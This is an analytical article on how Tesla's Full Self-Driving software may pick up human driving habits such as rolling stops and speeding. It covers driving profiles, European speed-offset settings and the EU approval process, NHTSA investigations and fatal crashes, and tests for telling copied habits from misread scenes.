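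According to TeslaMagz's *V14.3 (2026.2.9.6) Software Update*, Tesla improved the handling of small animals by concentrating on harder examples and "adding rewards for better proactive safety". It also improved stopping at yellow lights and the handling of complicated traffic signals by training on difficult examples from customers' cars. Customers' cars therefore still supply the situations, but a reward can now influence what the car learns to do in them.

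A reward for coming to rest before the line would be a direct way to teach full stops, and much easier to define than "drive like a five-star Uber driver". Tesla does not mention such a reward in its published notes, or explain how it weighs obeying the law against comfort or progress. A reward that penalised delay heavily enough could lead the car to roll through stops again.

The same release reduced "minor tailgating behaviors". Tesla did not give a cause. The network may have copied the habit from human drivers, who commonly follow too closely, but poor speed control could also produce it. The notes for version 14.3.8 in August still included the lines about tailgating and reinforcement learning, according to Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026).

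Version 15, which began reaching customers on 21 November 2026, draws on people's behaviour in new ways. Faisal (2026) reported in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* that Tesla trained the part of the network that interprets camera images on millions of internet videos. Nedelea reported in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the software also learns from the routes other Tesla drivers take at the start and end of their trips. This probably helps with driveways and car parks, but it could also teach the software a popular shortcut that drivers are not supposed to use.

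Tesla says version 15 needs critical interventions 25 times less often, but it has not published the rate it started from. A count of interventions would also miss most rolling stops, because a driver who is content to roll through a stop sign has no reason to intervene.

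## Driving-style profiles and the margin over the speed limit

Customers also influence how FSD drives by choosing a driving profile, which sets how cautious or assertive the software is. The software doesn't learn from this choice, because Tesla decides in advance what each profile permits. Until the 2022 recall, the profiles governed rolling stops. More recent disputes, especially in Europe, concern settings that let the car exceed the speed limit.

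### Chill, Average and Assertive

In October 2021, Tesla added a menu of three driving profiles, each with a short description on the car's screen. Tesla used the term "speed lane changes" for lane changes made to pass slower traffic rather than to follow the route.

| Profile | Following distance | Lane changes | Stop signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chill | "larger" | "fewer speed lane changes" | No mention |
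| Average | "medium" | No mention | "may perform rolling stops" |
| Assertive | "smaller" | "more frequent speed lane changes"; "will not exit passing lanes" | "may perform rolling stops" |

Tesla allowed rolling stops in the Average profile as well as the most aggressive one. Customers who chose Average, perhaps because they wanted an ordinary following distance, also allowed the car to roll through stop signs. The name was partly accurate, since most American drivers do roll, but it made a traffic offence look like a moderate choice. Customers who wanted full stops had to choose Chill and accept slower progress in traffic, though even Chill may have rolled. Tesla later withdrew the function from every profile, either as a precaution or because all three had it.

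The menu descriptions used the phrase "may perform rolling stops" because the car rolled only when the seven conditions in the recall filing held. The menu did not list those conditions, so a driver who had read only that phrase would not have known that the car was supposed to stop fully when a pedestrian was nearby, and might have mistaken a roll past a pedestrian for normal behaviour.

### How a setting changes the driving

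Tesla has not published the code behind the profiles, but the planner that Elluswamy described in 2021 suggests an easy way to build them. That planner compared possible paths by adding up penalties. A much simplified version is

J = w₁ × (time lost) + w₂ × (discomfort) + w₃ × (closeness to other vehicles)

and the car takes the path with the lowest J. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much each penalty counts, so a profile only has to change the weights.

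Suppose the car is behind a slow lorry. Staying there loses 20 seconds, while changing lanes loses no time but adds a 15-point penalty for discomfort and closeness. If each lost second adds half a point, the penalty for staying is 10 points and the car stays. If each second adds a full point, the penalty is 20 and the car changes lanes. Choosing a different profile from the menu would change this weight and so affect every overtaking decision the car makes.

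Following distance is simpler, because engineers can set it as a time gap. At 30 m/s (67 mph), a 3-second gap is 90 metres and a 1.5-second gap is 45 metres. If the car in front brakes hard and both cars can brake equally well, the gap must be at least as long as the car behind takes to start braking. A 1.5-second gap leaves a second to spare if software reacts in half a second, but no time to spare if a human supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to react. A more assertive profile therefore leaves the driver less able to correct the software's mistakes.

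A rolling stop is more like a permission than a weight, because the planner either may skip the full stop or may not. The first condition in Tesla's filing was that the customer had the function enabled.

Profiles are harder to build in an end-to-end network, which has no list of penalties to adjust. One general method is to give the network the profile as an extra input. In the notation used earlier for behaviour cloning, the network then learns

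q(a | o, z; θ)

where z is the style of driving. Engineers need clips labelled by style, and they could produce the labels automatically, for instance from how closely each driver follows other cars. The network learns to drive like the close followers when z is "assertive" and like the others when z is "chill".

This can bring in habits that nobody selected. Take 1,000 invented clips of empty all-way stops, in which 600 drivers stop fully and 400 roll, and label them by following distance:

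| Drivers in the clips | Full stops | Rolls | Likeliest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 who keep a long gap | 380 | 120 | Stop |
| 500 who keep a short gap | 220 | 280 | Roll |

A network that always takes the most likely action would stop at stop signs in the chill profile and roll through them in the assertive one, even though the engineers labelled the clips only by following distance. A customer who wanted the car to follow more closely in traffic would also get rolling stops, this time without an on-screen warning, because no one at the company would have decided to offer them.

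Engineers could instead use the same clips for every profile and vary the rewards in reinforcement learning, penalizing delay more in the faster profiles while keeping the reward for full stops constant. Tesla has not said which method it uses, so the example shows a general risk of learned profiles and may not apply to Tesla's.

### From Sloth to Mad Max

Tesla increased the number of profiles when it released version 14 in the United States in October 2025. There are now five: Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. According to Just Auto, they range from driving under the speed limit to exceeding it most aggressively. Tesla's release notes defined Sloth and Mad Max only by comparison with the profiles next to them. Sloth has lower speeds and more conservative lane selection than Chill, and Mad Max has higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than Hurry.

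At the same time, Tesla also removed the setting that let drivers choose exactly how far above the speed limit the car would go, such as 10 km/h. A columnist at Electrek called this setting a great feature and complained that "presets are not the same as control". The columnist finds Sloth and Chill too slow and usually drives in Standard. Magid, in *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, objects out of caution. Magid tried every profile except Mad Max and worried about danger and getting a ticket in all but two of those.

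Both complaints seem fair. Drivers who set a number know what they have asked for and can compare it with the sign. "Hurry" has no fixed speed, and Tesla can change what it means in an update without changing the name. The numerical setting was also easier to regulate, because an authority can test whether a car set to 10 km/h over the limit stays within that margin.

Presets have some merit too. A fixed margin stays the same in rain or beside a crowded pavement, while a profile can in principle allow a small excess on a motorway and none beside a school. The names of Tesla's profiles don't make clear whether they work this way.

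The Mad Max profile attracted the most attention. According to Magid, it ignores speed limits and reportedly may drive at up to 85 mph while weaving between lanes. In October 2025 NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla to gather more information and that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic law. A request for information does not commit the agency to a recall, but in the February 2023 recall it had already objected to a setting that let drivers exceed the speed limit.

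Customers choose Mad Max, as they chose the rolling-stop function, and breaking the law is a foreseeable result of both. Tesla specified seven conditions under which a car could roll through a stop sign, which gave NHTSA a definite function to object to. Tesla has published no comparable conditions for speeding, and the description "higher speeds than Hurry" gives NHTSA much less to object to.

### Speed Offset and Contextual Max Speed

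InsideEVs describes the American profiles as setting the software's temperament. Tesla does not offer them in Europe, where its cars have two narrower functions instead.

Speed Offset is a driver-chosen percentage that limits how far the car may exceed the speed limit it has detected. When the Dutch authority RDW first approved FSD in April 2026, drivers could set it as high as 50%. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explained that the car does not hold the higher speed continuously, as cruise control would, but keeps adapting its speed to the situation. In motorway conditions the car could not exceed Finland's maximum of 120 km/h.

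Contextual Max Speed raises the car's maximum speed in response to other traffic, without the driver setting it. Traficom says the car adapts to other vehicles if the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. Tesla used broader wording when it asked regulators to let the car drive at the appropriate speed for surrounding traffic in "certain cases", even above the detected limit.

The difference in wording matters because the car can't easily tell whether it has the wrong speed limit or the other drivers are speeding. In both cases, the other drivers are going faster than the limit the car has detected.

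Where speeding is common, the speed of traffic alone is weak evidence that a car has detected the wrong speed limit. Suppose, for illustration, that the car detects too low a limit on 50 of every 1,000 stretches of road, and that traffic exceeds the detected limit on 95% of those stretches. On the other 950, the detected limit is right, but traffic exceeds it on 30% of them. The car then meets traffic faster than the detected limit on 47.5 stretches where that limit is wrong and 285 where it is right. Only one case in seven is an error that needs correcting. In the other six, the car would be copying drivers who are breaking the law. Map data or a second look at the sign would improve these odds.

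Contextual Max Speed is another way for a car to pick up the human habit of speeding. It copies nearby drivers rather than the recordings used to train a cloned network, so removing every speeding driver from those recordings would not prevent this speeding.

### Tesla's study of driving above the limit

Tesla supported its request with an analysis it calls Study 8, which covers 708 randomly selected moments from its European engineering fleet. To qualify, a moment had to meet these criteria:

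- The car was in Europe, on a controlled-access road or a city street.
- The car detected at least one other vehicle ahead or behind, going the same way.
- A function that Tesla calls "vision max speed" had raised the car's maximum above the detected limit.
- The car was actually driving above that limit.

Vision max speed appears to be the engineering name for Contextual Max Speed. Tesla compared the car's speed with the median speed of the surrounding vehicles and with the speed of the fastest one. It excluded moments when either the car or the median vehicle was travelling below 25 km/h, which reduced the sample to 680.

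In 668 of the 680 moments (98%), the car was travelling at or below the median speed. In the other 12, it was slightly above the median but no faster than the fastest vehicle. Tesla's summary says the car was no faster than the fastest vehicle 99.9% of the time, which would fit one exception among the original 708 moments, presumably one of the low-speed ones.

The result is reasonable evidence that the function was not making the car race ahead of other traffic. A car that matched the traffic around it with small random errors would be above the median speed about half the time. Tesla's figure was fewer than 2% of cases, which suggests that the car usually went a little slower than its neighbours, unless Tesla counted near-ties as equal.

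Part of the result follows from how Tesla chose the moments, though. The function raises the maximum because other traffic is moving fast, so most of the sampled moments will have fast traffic. If only one other vehicle is nearby, its speed is both the median and the maximum. If that vehicle is directly ahead in the same lane, the car can't drive faster than it for long without hitting it.

A larger problem is that Tesla measured conformity with other drivers. Suppose five vehicles on a street with a 50 km/h limit are doing 58, 62, 64, 66 and 71 km/h, and the Tesla is doing 63. The Tesla is below the median of 64, so the moment counts among the 98%, even though the car is 26% over the limit. If all six vehicles went 10 km/h faster, the Tesla's result would be the same.

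Safety also depends on factors the comparison omits, such as whether people are crossing and how far ahead the road is visible. Tesla does not report crashes or near-crashes for these moments, or compare them with driving at the limit on the same roads. There is a reasonable argument that driving much more slowly than surrounding traffic is itself hazardous because it provokes overtaking and close following, but Study 8 doesn't test it, because every car in the study was already exceeding the detected limit.

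Tesla concludes that the function "corrects for incorrect speed limit determination". Supporting that conclusion would require checking the detected limit against the real one, and the published method includes no such check. Some of the 708 moments may have been lawful driving past a misread sign, and others may have been speeding along with other traffic. The study also cannot show how often the car exceeds the limit, because Tesla selected only moments when it did.

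The study also has little bearing on Speed Offset. Tesla selected moments by whether vision max speed had raised the maximum, and the cars came from its own engineering fleet. The study would not include a customer who sets the offset to 50% and drives down an empty street, because there would be no other vehicle for comparison.

### What the percentages mean on the road

A speed offset expressed as a percentage sounds milder than the resulting speeds. An offset of 50% allows 75 km/h under a 50 km/h limit, and 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, where people are likely to be crossing.

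The table gives stopping distances for a 30 km/h zone, assuming a one-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s², which is a hard stop on a dry road. The distance is *v* × 1 + *v*²/(2 × 7), with *v* in metres per second.

| Speed Offset | Highest speed | Distance needed to stop | Speed after 13.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 km/h | 13.3 m | 0 km/h |
| 10% | 33 km/h | 15.2 m | 18 km/h |
| 50% | 45 km/h | 23.7 m | 43 km/h |

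The last column shows what happens if a child steps out 13.3 metres ahead. A car at the limit stops just in time, but one at 45 km/h has barely begun to brake when it hits the child at 43 km/h. Even a car with the 10% offset hits the child at 18 km/h, although a driver would hardly notice the difference between 30 and 33 km/h on the screen.

Software may react in less than one second, which would shorten all three distances. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car at 45 km/h would still need about 15 metres to stop, about twice as far as a car at 30 km/h. Because the offset only sets a maximum speed, a car set to 50% may well drive more slowly near pedestrians, but the driver has no guarantee that it will.

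The percentage offset also applies to the detected limit, which may be wrong. If the car detects a 50 km/h limit in a 30 km/h zone, a 10% offset allows 55 km/h.

### Arguments over the margin

Tesla's main defence, according to InsideEVs, is that the driver remains in control and can take over at any time. Several governments accepted a version of this. In a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2026), an Estonian official said speeding was still a concern, but Estonia had approved the system because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility. Denmark's road authority said drivers using FSD are fully responsible, including for keeping to the speed limit.

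This correctly identifies who has broken the law when the car speeds, and it matches how regulators treat other cars. Traficom points out that any car can exceed the limit, with or without cruise control. But who is responsible afterwards doesn't settle whether an authority should approve a function that makes speeding easier. With an offset, the driver decides once and the software then drives above the limit, without the driver having to keep pressing the accelerator.

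The Swedish Transport Administration made a related objection in a letter of 30 April 2026 to the EU committee that votes on approval. It wrote that letting automated systems "systematically exceed legal speed limits" could undermine the law and the safety benefits people expect from automation, according to Claims Journal. The administration recommended a vote against approval unless Tesla removed this ability. A separate body, the Swedish Transport Agency, casts Sweden's vote. The agency had raised concerns with Tesla and RDW but said in June that it was still working out a Swedish position.

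The Swedish case seems to depend mainly on the word "systematically". A driver who speeds to catch a ferry commits an individual lapse, but a function present in every compatible car can turn a widespread but uneven habit into a standard feature. Jukka Juhola, a senior specialist at Traficom, similarly said that speeding is very common in Finland and that the agency had to assume it might be very common with this system too.

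Traficom also gave reasons for keeping the offset. If the car mistakes an 80 km/h road for a 50 km/h one, it may travel too slowly, and the offset lets the driver correct this. The manufacturer added that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers do not.

Misread speed limits are a real problem, but a standing offset is a poor remedy for an occasional error. In Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities, safety drivers intervened in 68 of 3,539 encounters with digital speed signs, or nearly 2%. If the car read an 80 limit as 50, the driver would need a 60% offset to correct it, which even the original setting did not allow. An offset large enough to help on the misread road also stays in force on the next road, where the car may read the sign correctly. A temporary correction that expires at the next sign would solve the problem with much less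 speeding. The driver can also press the accelerator.

The argument about disrupting traffic is stronger on a motorway, where large differences in speed are dangerous, than on a residential street, where a car at 30 km/h mostly just delays the drivers behind it. Any speeding driver could also make this argument, and applying it consistently would let the drivers on a road set its speed limit.

Traficom raised a more technical concern, that a system based on deep learning may struggle in situations it has not trained for. If careful drivers supplied most of the training clips, the data will contain few examples of driving at 45 km/h through a 30 km/h zone, and the network may be less reliable in that situation. Training on more speeding would improve its handling at those speeds, but would also teach it to speed. Traficom said that its overall view of FSD was positive and that the system had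 often made safer decisions than a human driver.

RDW defended its approval in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, citing more than 1,000 of its own test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing. It compared European data from test vehicles with FSD with data from recent Teslas without it, and concluded that the system is at least as safe as other driver-assistance systems. It also told Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

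Those tests were criticized the same week. NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026) reports that independent researchers had told Reuters that safety statistics Tesla gave RDW amounted to misleading marketing. NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports RDW's reply that Tesla had not provided misleading data. RDW's account of its own testing is a fairly good answer to the charge that it relied on Tesla's marketing, but it is less helpful on speed, because an overall comparison does not separate cars driving at the limit from cars driving 50% above it.

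The same is true of experience on the road. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system without what RDW calls "relevant incidents". That averages only 600 kilometres per car, and no incidents over the total distance is consistent with a rate of up to about one per 8 million kilometres. In late November RDW said it had still not had to intervene over a relevant incident, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026). Speeding through a village without hitting anyone would presumably not count as a relevant incident.

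The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026) went further than the Swedish administration on the law, arguing that Speed Offset breaches UN and EU rules. It asked the Commission and member states to reject both speed functions. None of the five exemptions in Tesla's request mentions a margin chosen by the driver. Tesla may have thought the existing rules already allowed one. If ETSC is right that they don't, the exemption for Contextual Max Speed would not obviously cover such a margin.

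Sweden and ETSC have the stronger argument about the 50% offset. Tesla identified a real problem with detecting speed limits, but the setting it offered went far beyond what was needed to fix that problem, and its published evidence concerns a different function. The case against Contextual Max Speed is less clear, because the function would be useful if Tesla could show that it mostly corrects wrong limits.

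### The 10% cap and the EU vote

Germany had the most influence on what happened next. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that Germany was uneasy about the 50% figure but said it would support EU approval if Tesla renamed the system and limited the offset to 10% (*荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*, 2026). Stan reported on 7 October that the German transport minister backed fast approval and that Tesla was offering a new name (*Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*, 2026).

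On 3 November RDW announced that it had approved a set of changes. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that Tesla itself had requested them. The maximum Speed Offset fell from 50% to 10%, and the setting now returns to zero each time the driver starts the car. According to 凤凰网, other speed-related functions are off by default. These presumably include Contextual Max Speed. RDW says the software is now called Tesla Assisted Driving on the car's screen and in the manual. Tesla is sending the changes over the air to cars with its Hardware 4 computer.

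The reset may matter as much as the cap. Previously, a driver could choose an offset once and it would stay in place. Now the car aims for the detected limit on every trip unless the driver asks to exceed it. Many people leave settings as they find them, so this will probably reduce speeding even among drivers who do not object to speeding.

The Swedish Transport Administration had demanded the removal of Speed Offset, but the cap only limits it. A driver can still set the car to drive at 55 km/h where the limit is 50 km/h. Reports of the changes don't mention any cap on Contextual Max Speed, so a driver who switches that on in fast traffic might exceed the limit by more than 10%. Tesla and RDW had given correcting misread signs as one reason for Speed Offset, but a 10% offset is too small to correct most of them, so the function now mainly allows slight speeding.

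The changes were enough for some governments. Finland's Traficom recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). BriefTea's *Tesla driver-assist system now legal in Finland* notes that Traficom did so after Tesla had tightened the speed settings, but said that recognition did not commit Finland in the EU vote. By early December twelve member states had recognised the approval, most recently Italy.

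Jakobi reported in *Tesla Assisted Driving* on 2 December that the European Commission was preparing a draft decision, but that everyone involved still thought technical changes were needed to resolve safety concerns. The Netherlands had submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November. Tesla had also agreed to require hands on the wheel above 130 km/h and to warn inattentive drivers earlier. On 4 December, Matta reported in *Tesla FSD* that the Commission was still asking for changes, while Musk hoped for approval before the end of the month.

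The EU moved the committee's meeting to 15 December, when the committee could vote, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Finland's reservation shows that the twelve countries that already allow the system won't necessarily all vote for it, but votes from Germany and France would represent a large share of the population. If the committee rejects the draft, the Dutch approval lapses after six months, and the national approvals based on it end too.

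ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains that if the exemption is approved, the Commission would have to propose changes to UN Regulation 171, the general rules for such systems. ETSC objects that the committee meets behind closed doors, with no formal opportunity for outside groups to comment. Traficom expects the rule changes to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the technology the exemption covers. If the exemption still includes Contextual Max Speed, other carmakers could then build cars that set their speed by the traffic around them.

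## Telling a copied habit from a malfunction

A car may drive above the speed limit because of a setting, a misread sign, or a habit learned from the people in its training clips. The same kinds of causes could also make it run a stop sign or enter the wrong lane.

### Four tests

Four questions help to separate the explanations.

| Question | Copied habit | Misread scene | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
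| Do people commonly do this in the same situation? | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Did the car's screen show the sign or signal correctly? | Usually | Often not | Usually |
| Does the behaviour change with the driving profile? | Possibly | Probably not | Yes |
| Does it recur at one site? | At most similar sites | Often at one site | Wherever the setting applies |

Comparing a car with human drivers works only if the situation is specific enough. Most drivers roll through empty intersections, but most don't roll into the path of crossing traffic.

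An error on the car's screen is good evidence that the system misread the scene, but a correct display is weaker evidence that it didn't, because an end-to-end network's steering and braking may not depend on the objects drawn on the screen.

If a car runs red lights equally often in every driving profile, the profile setting is probably not the cause. A difference between profiles doesn't rule out copying, though, because a network can learn different habits for each profile.

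A habit copied from drivers in general should appear at most intersections of the same kind, while a badly placed signal or a map error causes trouble in one place. A copied habit can also be limited to one junction if the local drivers all make the same illegal move there.

Investigators also have to establish whether the software was driving. In Katy, Texas, a Tesla left the road with its driver-assistance software on and killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Without a record of the pedals, people might well have blamed the software. NHTSA is also investigating the crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode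 Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

### Red lights, opposing lanes and turn-only lanes

NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 on 7 October 2025 into traffic violations by cars using FSD. It covers every Tesla equipped with the software, about 2.88 million vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the opening summary from its Office of Defects Investigation, lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. Forty-four of the incidents came from public complaints.

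| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or failing to stop properly at a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some complaints allege more than one of these, so the rows overlap.

NHTSA wrote that it had identified incidents in which manoeuvres "commanded by FSD" broke traffic law. The finding covers the software's role in some of the incidents, but not why it commanded those manoeuvres. The individual complaints remain allegations.

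In some of the red-light reports, the car allegedly failed to stop fully. This could be a copied habit, since drivers turning right on red may roll much as they do at stop signs. In at least some of the crashes, however, the car appears to have stopped completely and then driven into the intersection against the light, which few people do on purpose. Some owners also complained that the car failed to detect and display the correct signal, which suggests it misread the light.

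Another possibility is that the network learned a misleading cue from good driving. If drivers in the clips usually set off when the cars beside them do, the network might set off when only the neighbouring lane has a green arrow.

The best evidence for a local cause comes from Joppa, Maryland, where several of the incidents happened at one intersection. NHTSA learned this partly from the state's police and transportation authority, and concluded that the problem may be repeatable. If the 25 red-light reports had fallen at random on 100,000 equally busy intersections, the chance of at least two sharing an intersection would be about 0.3%, because 25 reports form 300 pairs. Real traffic is spread much less evenly, and one local driver may complain twice, but coincidence still seems unlikely.

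NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to address the issue at that intersection, but the agency's summary does not describe the change. If Tesla corrected a map, that would suggest a malfunction. Extra training clips would be harder to interpret, because Tesla could use them to correct either a misreading or a habit.

Copying could explain some of the opposing-lane reports. Human drivers cross a double yellow line to get round a parked lorry, and some cut the corner on a left turn. Some of the cars also allegedly tried to turn into a road past wrong-way signs. People hardly ever do that knowingly, so misreading is a more likely explanation than copying.

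People also go straight on from turn-only lanes, because they see the arrow too late or want to pass a queue. The software's history is more informative, since Tesla's February 2023 recall covered the same behaviour before the company had put its fully learned driver into customers' cars. A problem that occurs both before and after that change may come from something the two designs share, such as cameras that detect the arrow late, or it may have had a different cause each time.

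NHTSA's summary has no information about driving profiles, so the profile test can't be applied to these reports. Tesla introduced Mad Max the same month NHTSA opened the investigation, so that profile can hardly explain the incidents on the opening list. The older Assertive profile could have contributed to some of them.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla

In PE25012, NHTSA is mainly asking whether FSD makes unexpected manoeuvres that leave the driver too little time to intervene, not whether the cars copied people.

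The agency sent Tesla detailed questions on 3 December 2025, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. For each crash, it asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with these details among others:

- how the software classified the signals, signs and lane markings, and whether it was right;
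- whether that classification conflicted with the map;
- what the car showed the driver;
- what the software planned to do;
- how the driver used the steering, brake and accelerator.

For every incident, NHTSA also asked for the coordinates and the software and map versions. Full answers would give the results of the display and site tests in most cases, and would show whether a driver had overridden the software.

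None of NHTSA's questions mentions training data, labelling or human driving. The agency asked whether the owner had bought FSD, subscribed to it or was on a free trial, but not which profile the driver had selected. Asking for the profile too would have been easy, and would have made it much simpler to confirm or rule out a setting as the cause.

Tesla's answers to some of the broader questions could still include information about training. NHTSA asked Tesla to assess the causes and failure mechanisms, and to give the reason for every relevant software change. If Tesla had corrected a violation by removing clips of drivers who committed it, a complete answer would include that.

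NHTSA can also ask Tesla directly about design decisions. Electrek (2026) reported that the agency requested an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us" in a separate investigation of how FSD handles poor visibility. It could also request documents about how Tesla selects training clips.

### Where the investigation stands

Tesla's answers were originally due on 19 January 2026. A week earlier, Tesla asked for more time, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Its keyword searches had returned many irrelevant records, and staff still had 8,313 to check by hand at about 300 a day. After that, Tesla expected to process about 10 incidents a week. At that rate, the 80 reports NHTSA had already listed would take eight weeks if each was a separate incident.

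NHTSA later gave Tesla until 9 March to start producing vehicle logs, crash-recorder files and video. It extended the deadline for material on Tesla's own tests and software changes to 13 April, and agreed that this material would cover only FSD (Supervised). That excludes the software Tesla called FSD Beta, so the answers may not allow a comparison between the hand-written planner and the learned driver that replaced it. On 20 March, NHTSA extended the deadline for the last crash timelines to 17 April.

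PE25012 was still a preliminary evaluation that month, when Electrek counted it among three concurrent federal investigations of FSD. It does not appear to have closed or led to a recall since. In March, NHTSA did upgrade the visibility investigation to an engineering analysis, the next stage.

The public may never see the most useful answers. Tesla requested confidential treatment for one entire response in the visibility investigation, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

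### Robotaxis in school zones

The petition that NHTSA opened as DP26010 in October 2026 alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. It covers about 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles. NHTSA counts four reports, three from social media and one complaint that is presumably the petition itself. The agency has not established that any of the cars was speeding or what would have caused it.

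Days after Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin, NHTSA asked the company about online videos that allegedly showed one car in the wrong lane and another speeding, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025).

A car that speeds through a school zone could plausibly be copying human drivers, who commonly speed. But school zones are also easy to misread. The lower limit often applies only at certain hours or while lights are flashing, so a car could read the sign correctly and still misjudge whether the limit is in effect.

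Streetsblog USA (2025) reported that Austin officials had given Tesla maps of schools and school zones by June 2025. The maps make it less likely that a car there would fail to detect that it was near a school, though they may not show when the lower speed limit applies. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) links to a report that a Belgian safety group found Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits. This makes misreading somewhat more plausible, but European cars run different software from American robotaxis.

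A video that showed both the road and the car's screen would help a great deal. Suppose the normal limit is 35 mph and the school-zone limit is 20. If the screen shows 35 and the car is doing 34, the software has missed the school-zone limit. If the screen shows 20 and the car is doing 28, the software has probably detected the limit and exceeded it.

In the second case, the car might have learned to speed, Tesla might have allowed a margin over the limit, or the software might have been keeping up with other traffic. Any margin would presumably be Tesla's choice, because the passengers are not driving. Testers could repeat the drive on an empty road to remove the influence of traffic. A fixed margin should then produce about the same excess speed in every school zone, while a learned habit would probably vary with the road's width and layout, as human speeds do.

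### The fatal crash in Buena Vista

On 6 July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left, according to the state police. The Civic's 82-year-old driver died, and the four people in the Tesla were injured. Local reports did not mention driver-assistance software.

Electrek's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* connects the crash to a report Tesla filed with NHTSA. The match is Electrek's own, but it looks sound because both accounts describe a fatal Model 3 crash in that township, the times they give differ by only three minutes, and Electrek found no other fatal Tesla crash there that month.

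Tesla marked the driver-assistance system in that report as "Verified Engaged". The reporting rule covers any use in the 30 seconds before a crash, so a system was in use during that time, but not necessarily when the car reached the sign. Tesla redacted the software version and the description of the crash, so the public can't tell whether the car was using FSD or basic Autopilot.

Electrek thinks FSD is more likely, because basic Autopilot does not respond to stop signs. But this also means that a car on Autopilot will run any stop sign unless the driver brakes, so the failure itself is some evidence for Autopilot. Suppose FSD is on for 95 of every 100 approaches to stop signs made with either system, and dangerously fails to stop once in 10,000 approaches. Suppose Autopilot is on for the other 5, and its drivers forget to brake once in 500. The two systems would then cause almost equal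 numbers of these failures. The real rates are unknown, so Electrek may still be right.

Tesla also reported a speed of 4 mph before the crash. Electrek notes that this would fit a rolling stop but is hard to reconcile with a fatal impact, and suggests that the speed was measured earlier in the approach. A car moving at 4 mph that accelerates at 3 m/s² for three seconds reaches about 24 mph. Either the software or the driver could have caused that acceleration. Electrek speculates that drivers who hold a foot over the accelerator, ready to hurry FSD through slow stops, may sometimes press it by mistake.

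Even if FSD was driving, a copied habit of rolling through stops would not fully explain the crash, because the intersection was not empty. The software would probably also have had to miss the Civic or misjudge its path. The habit could still have contributed by leaving the software less time to detect the other car.

NHTSA counted no deaths when it opened investigation PE25012 three months later, so this crash was not on its list. The agency defined the alleged defect broadly enough to include stop-sign violations, though the violations it named are of other kinds.

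### Records and experiments that would settle the cause

Electrek has been matching other redacted reports to fatal crashes in a project called *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported three more. This matching can show that a system was reported as on, but not what it did.

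Reading the descriptions that Tesla redacts can change how a crash looks. When Tesla released its accounts of 17 robotaxi crashes in May 2026, Electrek concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of them, though a few were concerning. But the accounts were Tesla's own, and NHTSA is auditing the company's crash reporting because it identified numerous reports that arrived several months or more after the crash, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

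In the Buena Vista case, the software version, pedal record and video would probably show who was controlling the car and whether the software had detected the sign and the Civic. Tesla could replay the recorded approach in the same version, changing one thing at a time, to find out why the software went ahead. If the car stops when the sign is made larger or better lit, the software probably misread the scene. If it rolls through no matter how clear the sign is, and stops only when it detects crossing traffic, the cause looks more like a copied habit. Repeating the replay in each driving profile would test whether a setting caused the roll.

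Even that pattern would not prove that the software had copied people, because networks trained without human examples have also learned to stop only for traffic. Only Tesla has the data to test for copying. It would need to find the training clips most like the scene, count how many of the drivers rolled, and retrain the network without those clips. If the retrained network stopped and an otherwise identical one trained with the clips still rolled, copying would be the best explanation.

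Outside testers can still learn something from how often a violation happens. If a car rolls through half of all empty stop signs, 20 approaches will almost certainly reveal it. If it runs one red light in 5,000, testers would need about 15,000 approaches for a 95% chance of seeing a violation at least once. Testing could be far quicker at a site with repeated failures, like the one in Joppa, if testers get there before the manufacturer changes the software.

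## Ways to keep bad habits out of a learned driver

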